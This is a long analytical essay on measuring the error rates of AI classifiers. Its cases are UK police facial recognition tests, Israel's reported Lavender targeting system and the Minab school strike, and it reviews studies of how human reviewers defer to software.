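London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police already knew from tests by NIST, the US standards institute, that their facial recognition software did well. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), they asked Britain's National Physical Laboratory (2023) to find out how it did on the street. Counter Terror Business' *Research investigates use of Live Facial Recognition in Met* reports that, at a threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89% of the people it should have recognised and wrongly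 matched 0.017% of the others.

Police records alone could not have produced the 89%, because they don't show when a wanted person walks past unrecognised. The laboratory therefore sent known people through real crowds. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which reuses the video to evaluate a different company's software, describes the method. During five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022, 401 actors, extras and police cadets each walked past the cameras about ten times, among crowds totalling roughly 132,000 people. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge at every pass, so they could later count the passes that produced no match.

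The laboratory ran the new software with a list of 180,000 police photographs plus photographs of the volunteers. To count false alerts, it ran the video again without the volunteers' photographs, so any match to a volunteer was wrong.

| Threshold | Volunteers recognised | False alerts in 3,988 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 |

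Raising the threshold from 45 to 63 removed every false alert but lowered recall by about 11 points. The seven false alerts at threshold 55 came from only three people, and the published rates imply that one woman caused five of them, evidently because she looked like someone on the list. For false alerts, the sample was therefore 401 people rather than 3,988 passes. Similarly, a drone unit that flies ten times over a shed resembling a launcher has tested its classifier on only one shed.

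The recognition rate also varied by day. On Oxford Street it was 84% on 7 July, 91% on 14 July and 85% on 16 July, though all the test days were bright and sunny. Some of the variation may be due to different volunteers taking part on different days.

Although the crowds were real, the test was easier than police work in two ways. The volunteers' reference photographs were taken the same day, but a wanted person's may be years old. Staff also asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera. The laboratory accepts that some people in a real crowd hide their faces, on purpose or by accident, but it was measuring only how well the software performed on visible faces.

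### Alerts on the street

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 295 deployments of live facial recognition between 6 January and 16 October. In total, the systems scanned about 4.6 million faces and produced 2,878 alerts. Officers confirmed about 2,800 alerts as right and 17 as false. The force lists most of the rest as true but unconfirmed, presumably because officers didn't stop the person. Even if all of those were wrong, precision would be about 97%.

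If the software recognised 89% of the wanted people in these crowds, about one face in 1,500 belonged to someone on the list. The launchers in the earlier example were more common, but with a 1% false-positive rate, fewer than one alarm in ten was correct. Precision was much higher here because the police recorded only one false alert for every 270,000 faces.

The field rate is also about 46 times lower than the 0.017% measured in the 2022 test, probably mainly because the force set the threshold at 0.64 in 2026 instead of 0.6. The two rates also have different denominators. The force uses an estimate of the number of faces its cameras recorded, many of which may have been too blurred or turned too far away to match anyone, whereas the test volunteers walked towards the camera as instructed. The field rate has been steady. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports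 10 false alerts in more than three million faces for the year to September 2025.

The number of wanted people varied widely from place to place. In Lewisham on 13 May, the cameras scanned 7,158 faces and raised 15 alerts, all correct. In Leicester Square on 6 August, they scanned 28,189 faces and raised one alert, also correct. At the 2022 test's error rate, there would have been about one false alert in Lewisham and about five in Leicester Square, giving precisions of 92% and 17%.

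A trial at London railway stations is the extreme case. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces between February and July 2026 and got a single alert, which was false. Precision was zero, but the false-alert rate was, if anything, lower than the Metropolitan Police's. At the Metropolitan Police's rate of correct alerts, the trial would have produced about 300. A spokesperson said the force had begun the trial with a more limited watchlist, which probably explains most of the difference. The software may also have missed people, but nobody can tell without volunteers in the crowd.

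None of these police records include misses, so claims of perfect accuracy should be treated with caution. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police called its system "100 percent" accurate after 61 alerts without an error. Sixty-one correct alerts are consistent with a true precision as low as 95%, and they don't show how many wanted people the system missed.

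A low average error rate can also hide a higher rate for one group. Eight of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved black people. The Metropolitan Police said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. But if half of the faces scanned had belonged to black people, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about 5% of the time, and less often if their share was smaller. In the volunteer test, the other company's software wrongly matched black women on 2.7% of their passes and white volunteers on none, at threshold 50 with the full list of 180,000 photographs. The mix of people on the watchlist also affects such differences, so the software isn't their only cause. Similarly, a target classifier could have a low overall false-positive rate but make most of its errors on one kind of civilian truck.

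Police also run more than 300,000 searches a year that compare a face from stored footage with police photographs. The Home Secretary asked inspectors to review these searches, and they found that forces often lacked the information to judge how well the searches worked, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Some investigators acted on a possible match without corroborating it.

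### What a military could copy

The conditions that made these measurements possible differ from those of a war.

| | Hospital | Street camera | Strike in a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that an alarm was right | Tests and the course of the illness | The person's identity | Later images or intelligence, if any |
| Evidence of a miss | The patient becomes ill on the ward | None without volunteers | Sometimes an enemy attack |
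| Local records before use | Years of past patients | Earlier deployments | Few or none on a new front |
| Deliberate evasion | None | Some people hide their faces | Routine |
| Result of a false alarm | Unneeded checks or treatment | A stop, possibly an arrest | Possibly deaths |

The easiest practice to copy is running software in the background, as the four health systems did with Epic's old model. A unit could run a new classifier on its drone video for a few weeks while analysts worked as usual without seeing the output. Other analysts would then examine the objects on which the software and the first group disagreed. This would expose false alarms over local farm buildings before anyone acted on one. It would also give engineers images from the real mission without exposing anybody to the errors, which answers part of the case for fielding early. It would not reveal targets that both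 the software and the first group missed.

Setting the threshold separately for each place is also feasible, and the spread from 14 to 37 in the sepsis study suggests that it matters. This requires some labelled local examples, but far fewer than training a network. With 100 known targets from the new area, a unit could find the score that 90 of them exceed. With only 10, the true recall at a threshold chosen the same way might be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

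Militaries would find it harder to copy local retraining in full. A hospital can retrain a sepsis model on thousands of past patients whose outcomes it knows, and nobody is trying to disguise sepsis. A military may have a comparable archive for a region it has watched for years. On a new front, it has to collect and label the images first, as the Maven team did in Ukraine, and the enemy can change its camouflage in the meantime.

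An image-quality check would suit drones well. Software could withhold a label when the picture is too dark, too distant or taken from an untested angle, and request another pass or an analyst's opinion. As in the Thai clinics, this would move work to people rather than remove it. Bad images also tend to arrive together in war. If snow makes the software reject 70% of a day's images, the analysts get most of their old workload back on the day they may be busiest. An opponent who learns what triggers a rejection can also use smoke or netting to cause more of them.

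A military could also raise the threshold until false alarms almost disappear, as the Metropolitan Police did. The police can accept the missed matches because a wanted person who slips past one camera may well pass another, whereas a commander who misses a missile launcher may not get a second chance. Raising the threshold may also work less well for vehicles. A face matcher has a clear photograph of each individual it is looking for, while a target classifier has to recognise any member of a class, including versions its developers have never seen. If the classifier gives a fuel tanker the same score as a launcher, any threshold high enough to reject the tanker will also reject the launcher.

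Checking whether each alert was right is the practice that all the others depend on, and the one a military can copy least. Police check by talking to the person, within minutes and usually without lasting harm, so acting on alerts is an acceptable way for them to find the false ones. An army could do something similar where it uses a classifier to decide which vehicles to stop at a checkpoint or where to send a patrol. It could record each result and calculate the classifier's precision at that place. That figure wouldn't apply to strikes on vehicles far behind enemy lines, which differ from those at a checkpoint and which nobody can walk up to and inspect.

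## Counting a classifier's errors during a war

To calculate an error rate, analysts have to find out what each object really was. In a war, they can do this for some of the objects that the software flags or a unit strikes, but for hardly any others. The metrics they can calculate depend on which objects they checked.

### Checking only the alarms

The classifier in the earlier example searched 100,000 vehicles for 100 missile launchers and raised 1,094 alarms, 95 of them correct. If analysts check 200 randomly chosen alarms against what was really there, they will confirm about 17 launchers, so they can estimate precision at 8.7%, give or take 4 points. But they can't estimate recall from the alarms alone. If the area held 1,000 launchers and the classifier still found only 95, the alarms would look the same, but recall would be 9.5% instead of 95%.

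Checking the unflagged vehicles for misses is slow because misses are rare. Only five of the 98,906 unflagged vehicles are launchers, so an analyst who examined 1,000 of them at random would have a 95% chance of finding none. In practice, analysts usually learn of a missed launcher when it fires or an informant reports it. This shows that the classifier missed at least one launcher, but not how many it missed in total.

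Analysts can sometimes work out the false-positive rate indirectly. If they know that the software examined about 100,000 vehicles, nearly all of them harmless, then 999 false alarms give a rate of about 1%. They can't do this over open country, where they don't know how many vehicles the software examined.

Units also look hardest at the alarms they mean to strike, so the alarms they check aren't a random sample. If the staff pick the 60 most convincing alarms and 54 of these prove to be launchers, a commander can truthfully report that 90% were right. That figure describes the classifier and the staff together, while the classifier's own precision is still 8.7%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It occurs, for example, when doctors order biopsies mostly for patients whose scans look suspicious, so cancers in patients with normal-looking scans go uncounted.

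| Objects checked | What the check can measure | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all alarms | Precision | Recall; usually the false-positive rate |
| Only the objects struck | Precision of software and staff together | The classifier's own precision; recall |
| Targets that another source found | Recall on those targets | Targets that both missed |
| Random sample of everything examined | False-positive rate | Recall, unless the sample is huge |
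| Launchers that fired | A minimum number of misses | The total number of misses |

### Damage assessment as evidence

After a strike, analysts compare images from before and after to judge whether the weapon hit, how much it destroyed, and whether the target can still function. They normally take the target's identity from the file that led to the strike. They can therefore record a burnt-out lorry as a destroyed launcher if the file lists it as a launcher, much as the dummy tanks in Kosovo could be mistaken for real ones.

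The aftermath of a strike sometimes reveals what the object was, because ammunition explodes, wreckage shows a missile tube, or troops reach the site. But this evidence tends to confirm identifications more often than it refutes them. In a hypothetical case, a unit strikes 100 objects identified as launchers, of which 70 are launchers and 30 are ordinary lorries. Half of the launchers explode in a way that identifies them, while analysts can positively recognise only three of the wrecks as lorries. Launchers then make up 35 of the 38 objects whose identity is settled, or 92%, compared with 70% of all the objects struck.

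Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Maven Smart System can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. If a damage report records only that the weapon hit, this process speeds up the next round of strikes without correcting any misidentified target.

### The Lavender sample

Militaries seldom publish the checks they do carry out. The best-known wartime check of a targeting system became public only because officers spoke anonymously to a journalist. For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said that the Lavender system, which scores people rather than images, rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. It was trained on data about known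 members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

The officers said intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected, about two weeks into the war. The staff found Lavender 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence, and one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. Four of the six sources said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people.

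The IDF, Israel's military, rejects this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that the IDF uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It also said its directives require analysts to verify every target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

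Abraham also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of a data science centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The lecturer described software that the army first used in May 2021 to find people who resembled known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people take the final decisions. His description is hard to reconcile with the denial that any such software exists, but it doesn't confirm the 90% figure or how officers used Lavender after October 2023.

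RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the reported claims unless the army gives them access to its systems. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage isn't independent confirmation.

### What the 90% could measure

The staff drew the sample from people whom Lavender had marked, so the 90% is an estimate of precision. If it applied to all 37,000, about 33,300 of them belonged to an armed group and 3,700 did not.

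The sample can't show how many members Lavender failed to mark. Its recall would have been 83% if the groups had 40,000 members in all and 56% if they had 60,000, but the staff would have seen the same 90% in either case.

Calculating the false-positive rate also requires knowing how many people in Gaza were not members, a number that comes from outside the sample. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so 3,700 wrong marks would give a rate below 0.2%. This sounds far better than "10% wrong", although both figures describe the same 3,700 people. Leaving out women and children, few of whom would be expected to be fighters, would raise the rate several times.

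Chance adds some uncertainty to the precision. For a random sample of 300 cases, the usual 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points

The true precision could then plausibly lie between 86.6% and 93.4%, so roughly 2,400 to 5,000 of the 37,000 marks would be wrong. A sample of 900 cases would have reduced the margin to 2 points. The smaller sample was still decent for a quick wartime check, and a bigger one would not have reduced the larger problems.

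Lavender's reported 10% error rate depends on what "member" means. The investigation describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere describes the wrong 10% as people outside its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so the first definition can include many police officers and civil servants whom the second excludes. One source asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or someone who has left, counts as a member. Another, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that its training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry.

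If the checkers approved 270 of 300 cases, and 60 of the 270 were police, helpers or former members, a stricter definition that excluded those groups would lower precision from 90% to 70%, a drop six times the sampling error. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have recorded the software's mistakes as successes.

Errors can also occur after a person is listed but before the strike. A senior officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. Checking whether the named person belonged to Hamas would not catch these mistakes, because it would not show who had the phone. If 5% of the correctly marked people had passed on their phones, only 85.5% of the marks would lead to a Hamas member.

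The same officer said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold. Mistakes are probably more common among the people a lower threshold adds. If Lavender marked 20,000 people with 90% precision, and a lower threshold added 17,000 with 60% precision, the precision of the whole list would fall to 76%. He recalled that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to mark civil defence workers and police officers. The threshold in force when the staff took their sample is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 90% ever applied to all 37,000.

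The result could have become outdated even if the threshold had not changed. A book by Unit 8200's commander, which describes a similar system without naming Lavender, lists changing phones every few months as a feature that can raise a person's rating. Another source said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war. If Lavender used that feature, the war would have raised civilians' ratings. The army would have needed to check a new sample after each change to the threshold or definition, and regularly in between.

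### Later figures from Gaza

None of the later reports below gives a new error rate for Lavender, though people sometimes read them that way. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers Israeli Military’s Use of Digital Tools in Gaza* (2024) found that four Israeli tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, which is a reason to expect errors but doesn't show how many occurred. The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, a legal analysis that warns of false positives, takes its description of Lavender from media reports.

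Abraham's *83% of those killed in Gaza are civilians per Israel’s own data* (2025) cites a classified Israeli database showing that by May 2025 the army believed it had killed some 8,900 militants, which implied that at least 83% of the dead were civilians. Israel Hayom's *How 3 outlets distorted Gaza casualty data* (2025) objects that this calculation counts fighters from smaller armed groups as civilians.

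Even if the 83% figure for civilian deaths is right, it doesn't measure how often Israel misidentified its targets. If every strike killed a correctly identified fighter at home along with five civilians, 83% of the dead would be civilians, but precision would be 100%.

Detention comes closer to a check on identity, because interrogators can question a prisoner. According to +972 Magazine's *Israeli intelligence data*, Israel classed only one in four detainees from Gaza as militants in its records. The article also cites senior officers who told Haaretz in December 2023 that "85 to 90 percent" of a group of photographed detainees were not Hamas members. But an army can detain people for many reasons and without using Lavender, so these figures don't measure the error rate of Lavender's lists.

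### The stale record in Minab

A wrong target can pass through an AI system without the classifier having made an error. When US missiles struck the school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the wrong label came from a database. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission found that two cruise missiles had killed 157 people, 123 of them children. Other counts are higher, including at least 168 in early reports.

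US records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noted changes there in 2019. The analyst used a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. The central database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

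A classifier error is a wrong label for what a sensor shows. The Minab label was right until the building's use changed. A perfect image classifier would have made no difference if nobody ran it on the building. The change was visible. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, so it would date from about 2019, several years after the wall had separated the school from the base. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that satellite images showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings years before the attack.

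Accounts of AI's role in the strike have changed. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts behind the target lists. They said the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the site would have been a fixed target from a list compiled over decades. Reviewers who noticed an anomaly could request a computer comparison of old and new images, but it was unclear whether anyone had done so.

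In October, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day, according to EconoTimes. Some staff at US Central Command had relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a tool that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites a source who says the tool has already found some anomalies, but it doesn't give a number.

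The accounts from March and October are compatible. People left a wrong entry in the database, and the software may then have passed it on as a recommendation. The October details all come from Bloomberg's anonymous sources, even when other outlets repeat them.

The public record doesn't establish which part of Maven proposed the site. Maven uses image-recognition models, stored intelligence and a language model that summarises documents. If an image model labelled the school a military building in a recent picture, the strike counts as a false positive for that model. If a program compared old and new pictures and failed to report the wall, that counts as a miss. If nobody ran either, the image models made no error, even though the targeting process as a whole failed terribly. A damage assessment based only on whether the missiles hit the listed building would have counted the strike as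 a success.

It is also unclear whether anyone carried out an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believes a person made the final decision, but that was his own assessment. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. On 22 November, the Russian regional outlet 72news.ru, citing The Atlantic, still described the causes as unexplained in *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

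The campaign's totals aren't enough to calculate an error rate. Klare reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days and called all of them legitimate. One acknowledged mistake in 13,000 would mean an error rate of 0.008% only if someone had checked the other 12,999 and found them correct. If the true rate were near 1%, auditors could measure it to within half a percentage point by determining the identity of about 1,400 randomly chosen targets.

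### Whether better records could give usable rates

Militaries could probably count far more errors than they do. Software can log every detection, which a soldier with binoculars can't. Satellites return to the same place, so an object that is ambiguous in one image may be clear in a later one. After a war, auditors may gain access to captured files, prisoners and the sites. In Minab, outsiders dated the wall from archived satellite images and identified the missile from its fragments. The Defense Science Board could count Patriot's errors in 2003 because the coalition knew which aircraft were its own.

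Auditors can also correct for selective checking if they sample at random from both the accepted and the dismissed alarms. In the launcher example, the staff accepted 60 of the 1,094 alarms and dismissed 1,034. Auditors examine 30 of the accepted alarms and find 27 launchers, then examine 200 of the dismissed ones and find 8. Scaling up these results gives 54 launchers among the accepted alarms and about 41 that the staff wrongly dismissed. The estimated precision is therefore 95 out of 1,094, or 8.7%, which is the correct figure.

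Estimating a classifier's recall requires a second, independent search for the same targets. If radio intercepts locate 50 launchers and the classifier had flagged 40 of them, its recall appears to be 80%. This method overestimates recall when both searches tend to miss the same launchers. For example, if 40 of 100 launchers are hidden under nets and not transmitting, both searches might miss them. If the classifier found 48 of the other 60, the comparison would still give 80%, but the true recall would be 48%.

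Auditors will be unable to resolve many cases, and they should report those cases as unresolved. If they examine 300 alarms and find 180 right, 30 wrong and 90 impossible to settle, precision is between 60% and 90%. Dropping the 90 would give 86%, but that assumes the unresolved cases resemble the resolved ones, which is doubtful in a war.

The later evidence also has to be independent of the software. Israel could compare Lavender's list with its database of dead militants to calculate how many of the marked people it killed were militants. But the result would mean little if analysts had entered some of the dead as militants because Lavender had marked them.

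To make such audits possible, a military would need to keep:

- every detection, including those that staff dismissed, with its image, confidence score, threshold and software version;
- a random selection of the raw imagery in which the software flagged nothing, so that auditors can look for misses;
- the definition of the target class in force on that day, since a change in who counts as a member changes the score;
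- the source and date of every database entry used, and the date of the newest image that anyone examined;
- each reviewer's decision and reasons, written before the strike;
- a finding on the object's identity after the strike, separate from the damage report, with "unknown" as a permitted answer.

If engineers update the software often, they will usually have replaced the audited version by the time an audit is finished. Audits can still show which kinds of object the software tends to confuse and whether successive versions are improving.

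Secrecy would still be an obstacle, but a smaller one, because a military could give cleared auditors the full records and publish only the total counts, which reveal no locations or informants. It would have some reason not to publish the counts for each condition, since an enemy who knew that recall fell to 30% in snow would move its tanks when it snowed. But that risk doesn't justify keeping those counts from the commanders who use the software.

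## Human reviewers and the comparison with human error

People who want to field a classifier despite its errors often say that a person checks its output before anyone fires, and that the software only has to make fewer mistakes than people working without it. These claims need different evidence because either can be true without the other. Reviewers might remove most of a poor classifier's false alarms, or a good classifier might outperform unaided analysts even though its reviewers catch almost none of its mistakes.

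### What a reviewer does to the launcher alarms

The classifier that searched 100,000 vehicles for 100 missile launchers raised 95 true alarms and 999 false ones. If a reviewer checks every alarm and passes 95% of the true ones, precision after the review depends on how many false alarms the reviewer rejects.

| False alarms rejected | Launchers passed | Other vehicles passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
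| None (no review) | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 60% | 90 | 400 | 18% |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 99% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Even after the reviewer rejects 90% of the false alarms, more than half of the vehicles that pass are harmless. The reviewer also rejects about five launchers and can't recover the five that the classifier missed.

Like a second sensor, a review multiplies the ratio of true to false alarms by the share of true alarms it passes divided by the share of false alarms it passes. For the reviewer who rejects 90% of false alarms, that is 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5. A second reviewer with the same rates would multiply the ratio by 9.5 again and raise precision to 90%, if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent.

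### Errors that people and software share

The harmless vehicles that reviewers see are the ones the classifier mistook for launchers, and some of these will look like launchers to a person too. Suppose 300 of the 999 false alarms are long fuel tankers, and a reviewer rejects only 40% of these but 90% of the rest. About 250 false alarms then pass review instead of 100, and precision is 27% instead of 47%. A second reviewer who finds the same tankers just as confusing raises precision to 43% instead of 90%.

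In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with faces. For each of four commercial face recognition programs of similar accuracy, they found pairs of different people whom the program would wrongly match. They asked 801 untrained volunteers to judge 12 pairs each, nine of different people and three of the same person. The volunteers didn't see the program's answer, so deference to the software can't explain their mistakes.

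The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches that a program makes only at a loose threshold, but 21% of those that it still makes at a strict one. The pairs of faces that the software scored as most similar also tended to fool people. Reviewers therefore removed a smaller share of the errors at the strict threshold, although it was still much safer overall. In a million comparisons of different people, a threshold that allows one false match in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers like these would accept just under 100. A threshold that allows one in 100,000 produces 10, and they would accept about two.

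The volunteers also rejected a third of the true matches. The true matches were hard cases, the lowest-scoring ones the researchers could use, and the volunteers may have favoured answering "different" because most of the pairs were different. If military reviewers performed the same way on the launcher alarms, they would pass only 64 of the 95 launchers, with a precision between 23% and 43%.

The volunteers' error rate on the hardest false matches also varied nearly twofold between programs that were about equally accurate. A military choosing between two classifiers with the same test score could therefore prefer the one whose mistakes its analysts notice more often.

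Checking an alarm against different evidence should help more than having another person look at the same picture. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in July by three members of the US House, that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. But a non-AI source can also be wrong, as the out-of-date database entry for the school in Minab was.

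### Experiments on following the software's advice

Reviewers in the field usually see the software's answer, which can change their own. They can rely too heavily on the software (automation bias) or reject advice they should have followed (algorithm aversion).

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

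In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people with a modest amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

The 23% includes people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so it isn't a rate of automation bias. Many participants also had good reason to want help, since in practice rounds without a time limit they identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly, barely better than a coin toss.

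Soldiers may do better than the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check it, cadets switched to the AI's answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the public.

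Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but they didn't test this. The cadets were students rather than serving analysts, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates algorithm aversion, because the number of trials roughly matches all the easier rounds with AI advice. The 45% therefore seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice, so they had nothing to change. The 8.3% and 18.2% may be too low for a similar reason, since people whose first answer was already wrong had no correct answer to abandon.

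Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger deference in a simulated drone mission. Each participant saw eight aerial images, each labeled with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

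| | 135 people, in a laboratory | 423 people, online |
|---|---|---|
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after it disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot disagreed in half of the trials, and people almost always kept their answer when it agreed, so accuracy across all trials fell to roughly 63% in the laboratory and 53% online. People who kept their answer after the robot agreed also became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

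Militaries could ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the software's. In this experiment, most people still dropped their first answer when the robot disagreed. Recording that answer would still be worthwhile, because a supervisor could then send every disagreement to a third person instead of letting the reviewer defer to the software.

*People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes a simpler test, in which participants had to say which of several people was a terrorist. When they heard that an AI had picked person C, 35% chose C, but almost nobody did without the AI's answer. Several of those who copied the AI explained their choice by saying that AI doesn't make mistakes.

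The cadets and the drone-mission participants probably differed in large part because of what they could check. The cadets could compare the picture with a guide to wing and tail shapes. The drone-mission participants could no longer see the symbol, so they had only a memory that they didn't trust, and those who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to reverse it. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to how militaries identify targets. Their findings may still apply when a reviewer has little to check the software against, as with a blurred shape in snow or a claim that a man belongs to an armed group.

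More accurate software can also make reviewers more likely to accept its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people followed wrong advice more often when the software had been consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. So a reviewer's rejection rate measured on one version of a classifier may not hold for a more accurate version.

### Review times in the field

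One Israeli officer reported that reviewing each Lavender target took 20 seconds. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 people on the list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Twenty seconds may be enough to see that a picture shows a tractor rather than a tank, but it is hardly enough to read, let alone question, the evidence that someone belongs to an armed group.

The Israeli military disputes the officer's account. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, giving the officers more time would not have solved the problem, because commanders would still have accepted the same level of uncertainty.

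In the best-known account from Maven, which Kraus quotes from Manson's book, an officer described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." Speed alone doesn't prove that the officer was careless, since anyone would quickly accept a series of clear pictures of tanks on a road. But more than nine in ten of the launcher alarms are false, so a long run of acceptances there would almost certainly include mistakes. A unit can judge such a run only if it has some idea of how many of the alarms are likely to be false.

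Faster targeting also leaves less time for each review unless the staff grows. *Point, click, destroy* reports 5,000 targets a day. Reviewing each for 20 seconds would take 28 hours of work a day, which four people could do in eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes each, it would take 833 hours and more than 100 people. Maven's main selling point is saving staff, so commanders will be tempted to choose the shorter review.

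Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists speakers from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others. The experiments make the witnesses' concern plausible, but a military would have to count how many false alarms its own reviewers reject to know how serious the problem is.

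### The case that software beats people

A classifier could still be worth using even if its reviewers caught few of its errors, as long as people working alone made more. There is good reason to think they sometimes do, because people get tired, look away, and can't watch every part of a video frame at once.

*Point, click, destroy* describes a test of Maven on video from a US drone operation. US forces were about to launch a strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd who had walked into the field of view 40 seconds earlier. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second.

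Using the same video made this a fairer test than most, and 39 seconds can decide whether someone lives. But the team tried the software on this video because it already knew an analyst had been slow, and testing only on footage where people did badly makes the software look better than it is. The review also doesn't give the number of rocks and bushes that Maven labelled as people. If it drew 30 wrong boxes along with the right one, the analyst might have needed another 40 seconds to find the shepherd among them.

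False alarms do much less harm when the software is used to stop strikes. Suppose it warns of a civilian in 20 of 100 planned strikes and is right five times. Crews delay 15 strikes unnecessarily and avoid killing civilians in the other five. A precision of 25% would be far too low for a list of targets, but many commanders would accept it in a warning system. The shepherd test is therefore better evidence for using classifiers to spot civilians than for using them to nominate targets.

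The Maven team member's claim that AI would have saved the ten civilians killed in the Kabul drone strike of August 2021 is harder to judge. US forces, who did not use Maven for the strike, attacked mainly because they mistook the driver, an aid worker, for an Islamic State bomber. An image classifier that correctly labelled his car as a vehicle would not have corrected that mistake, though one that detected children near the car in time might have stopped the strike. Nobody has published a test of Maven on the video, so the claim remains a guess.

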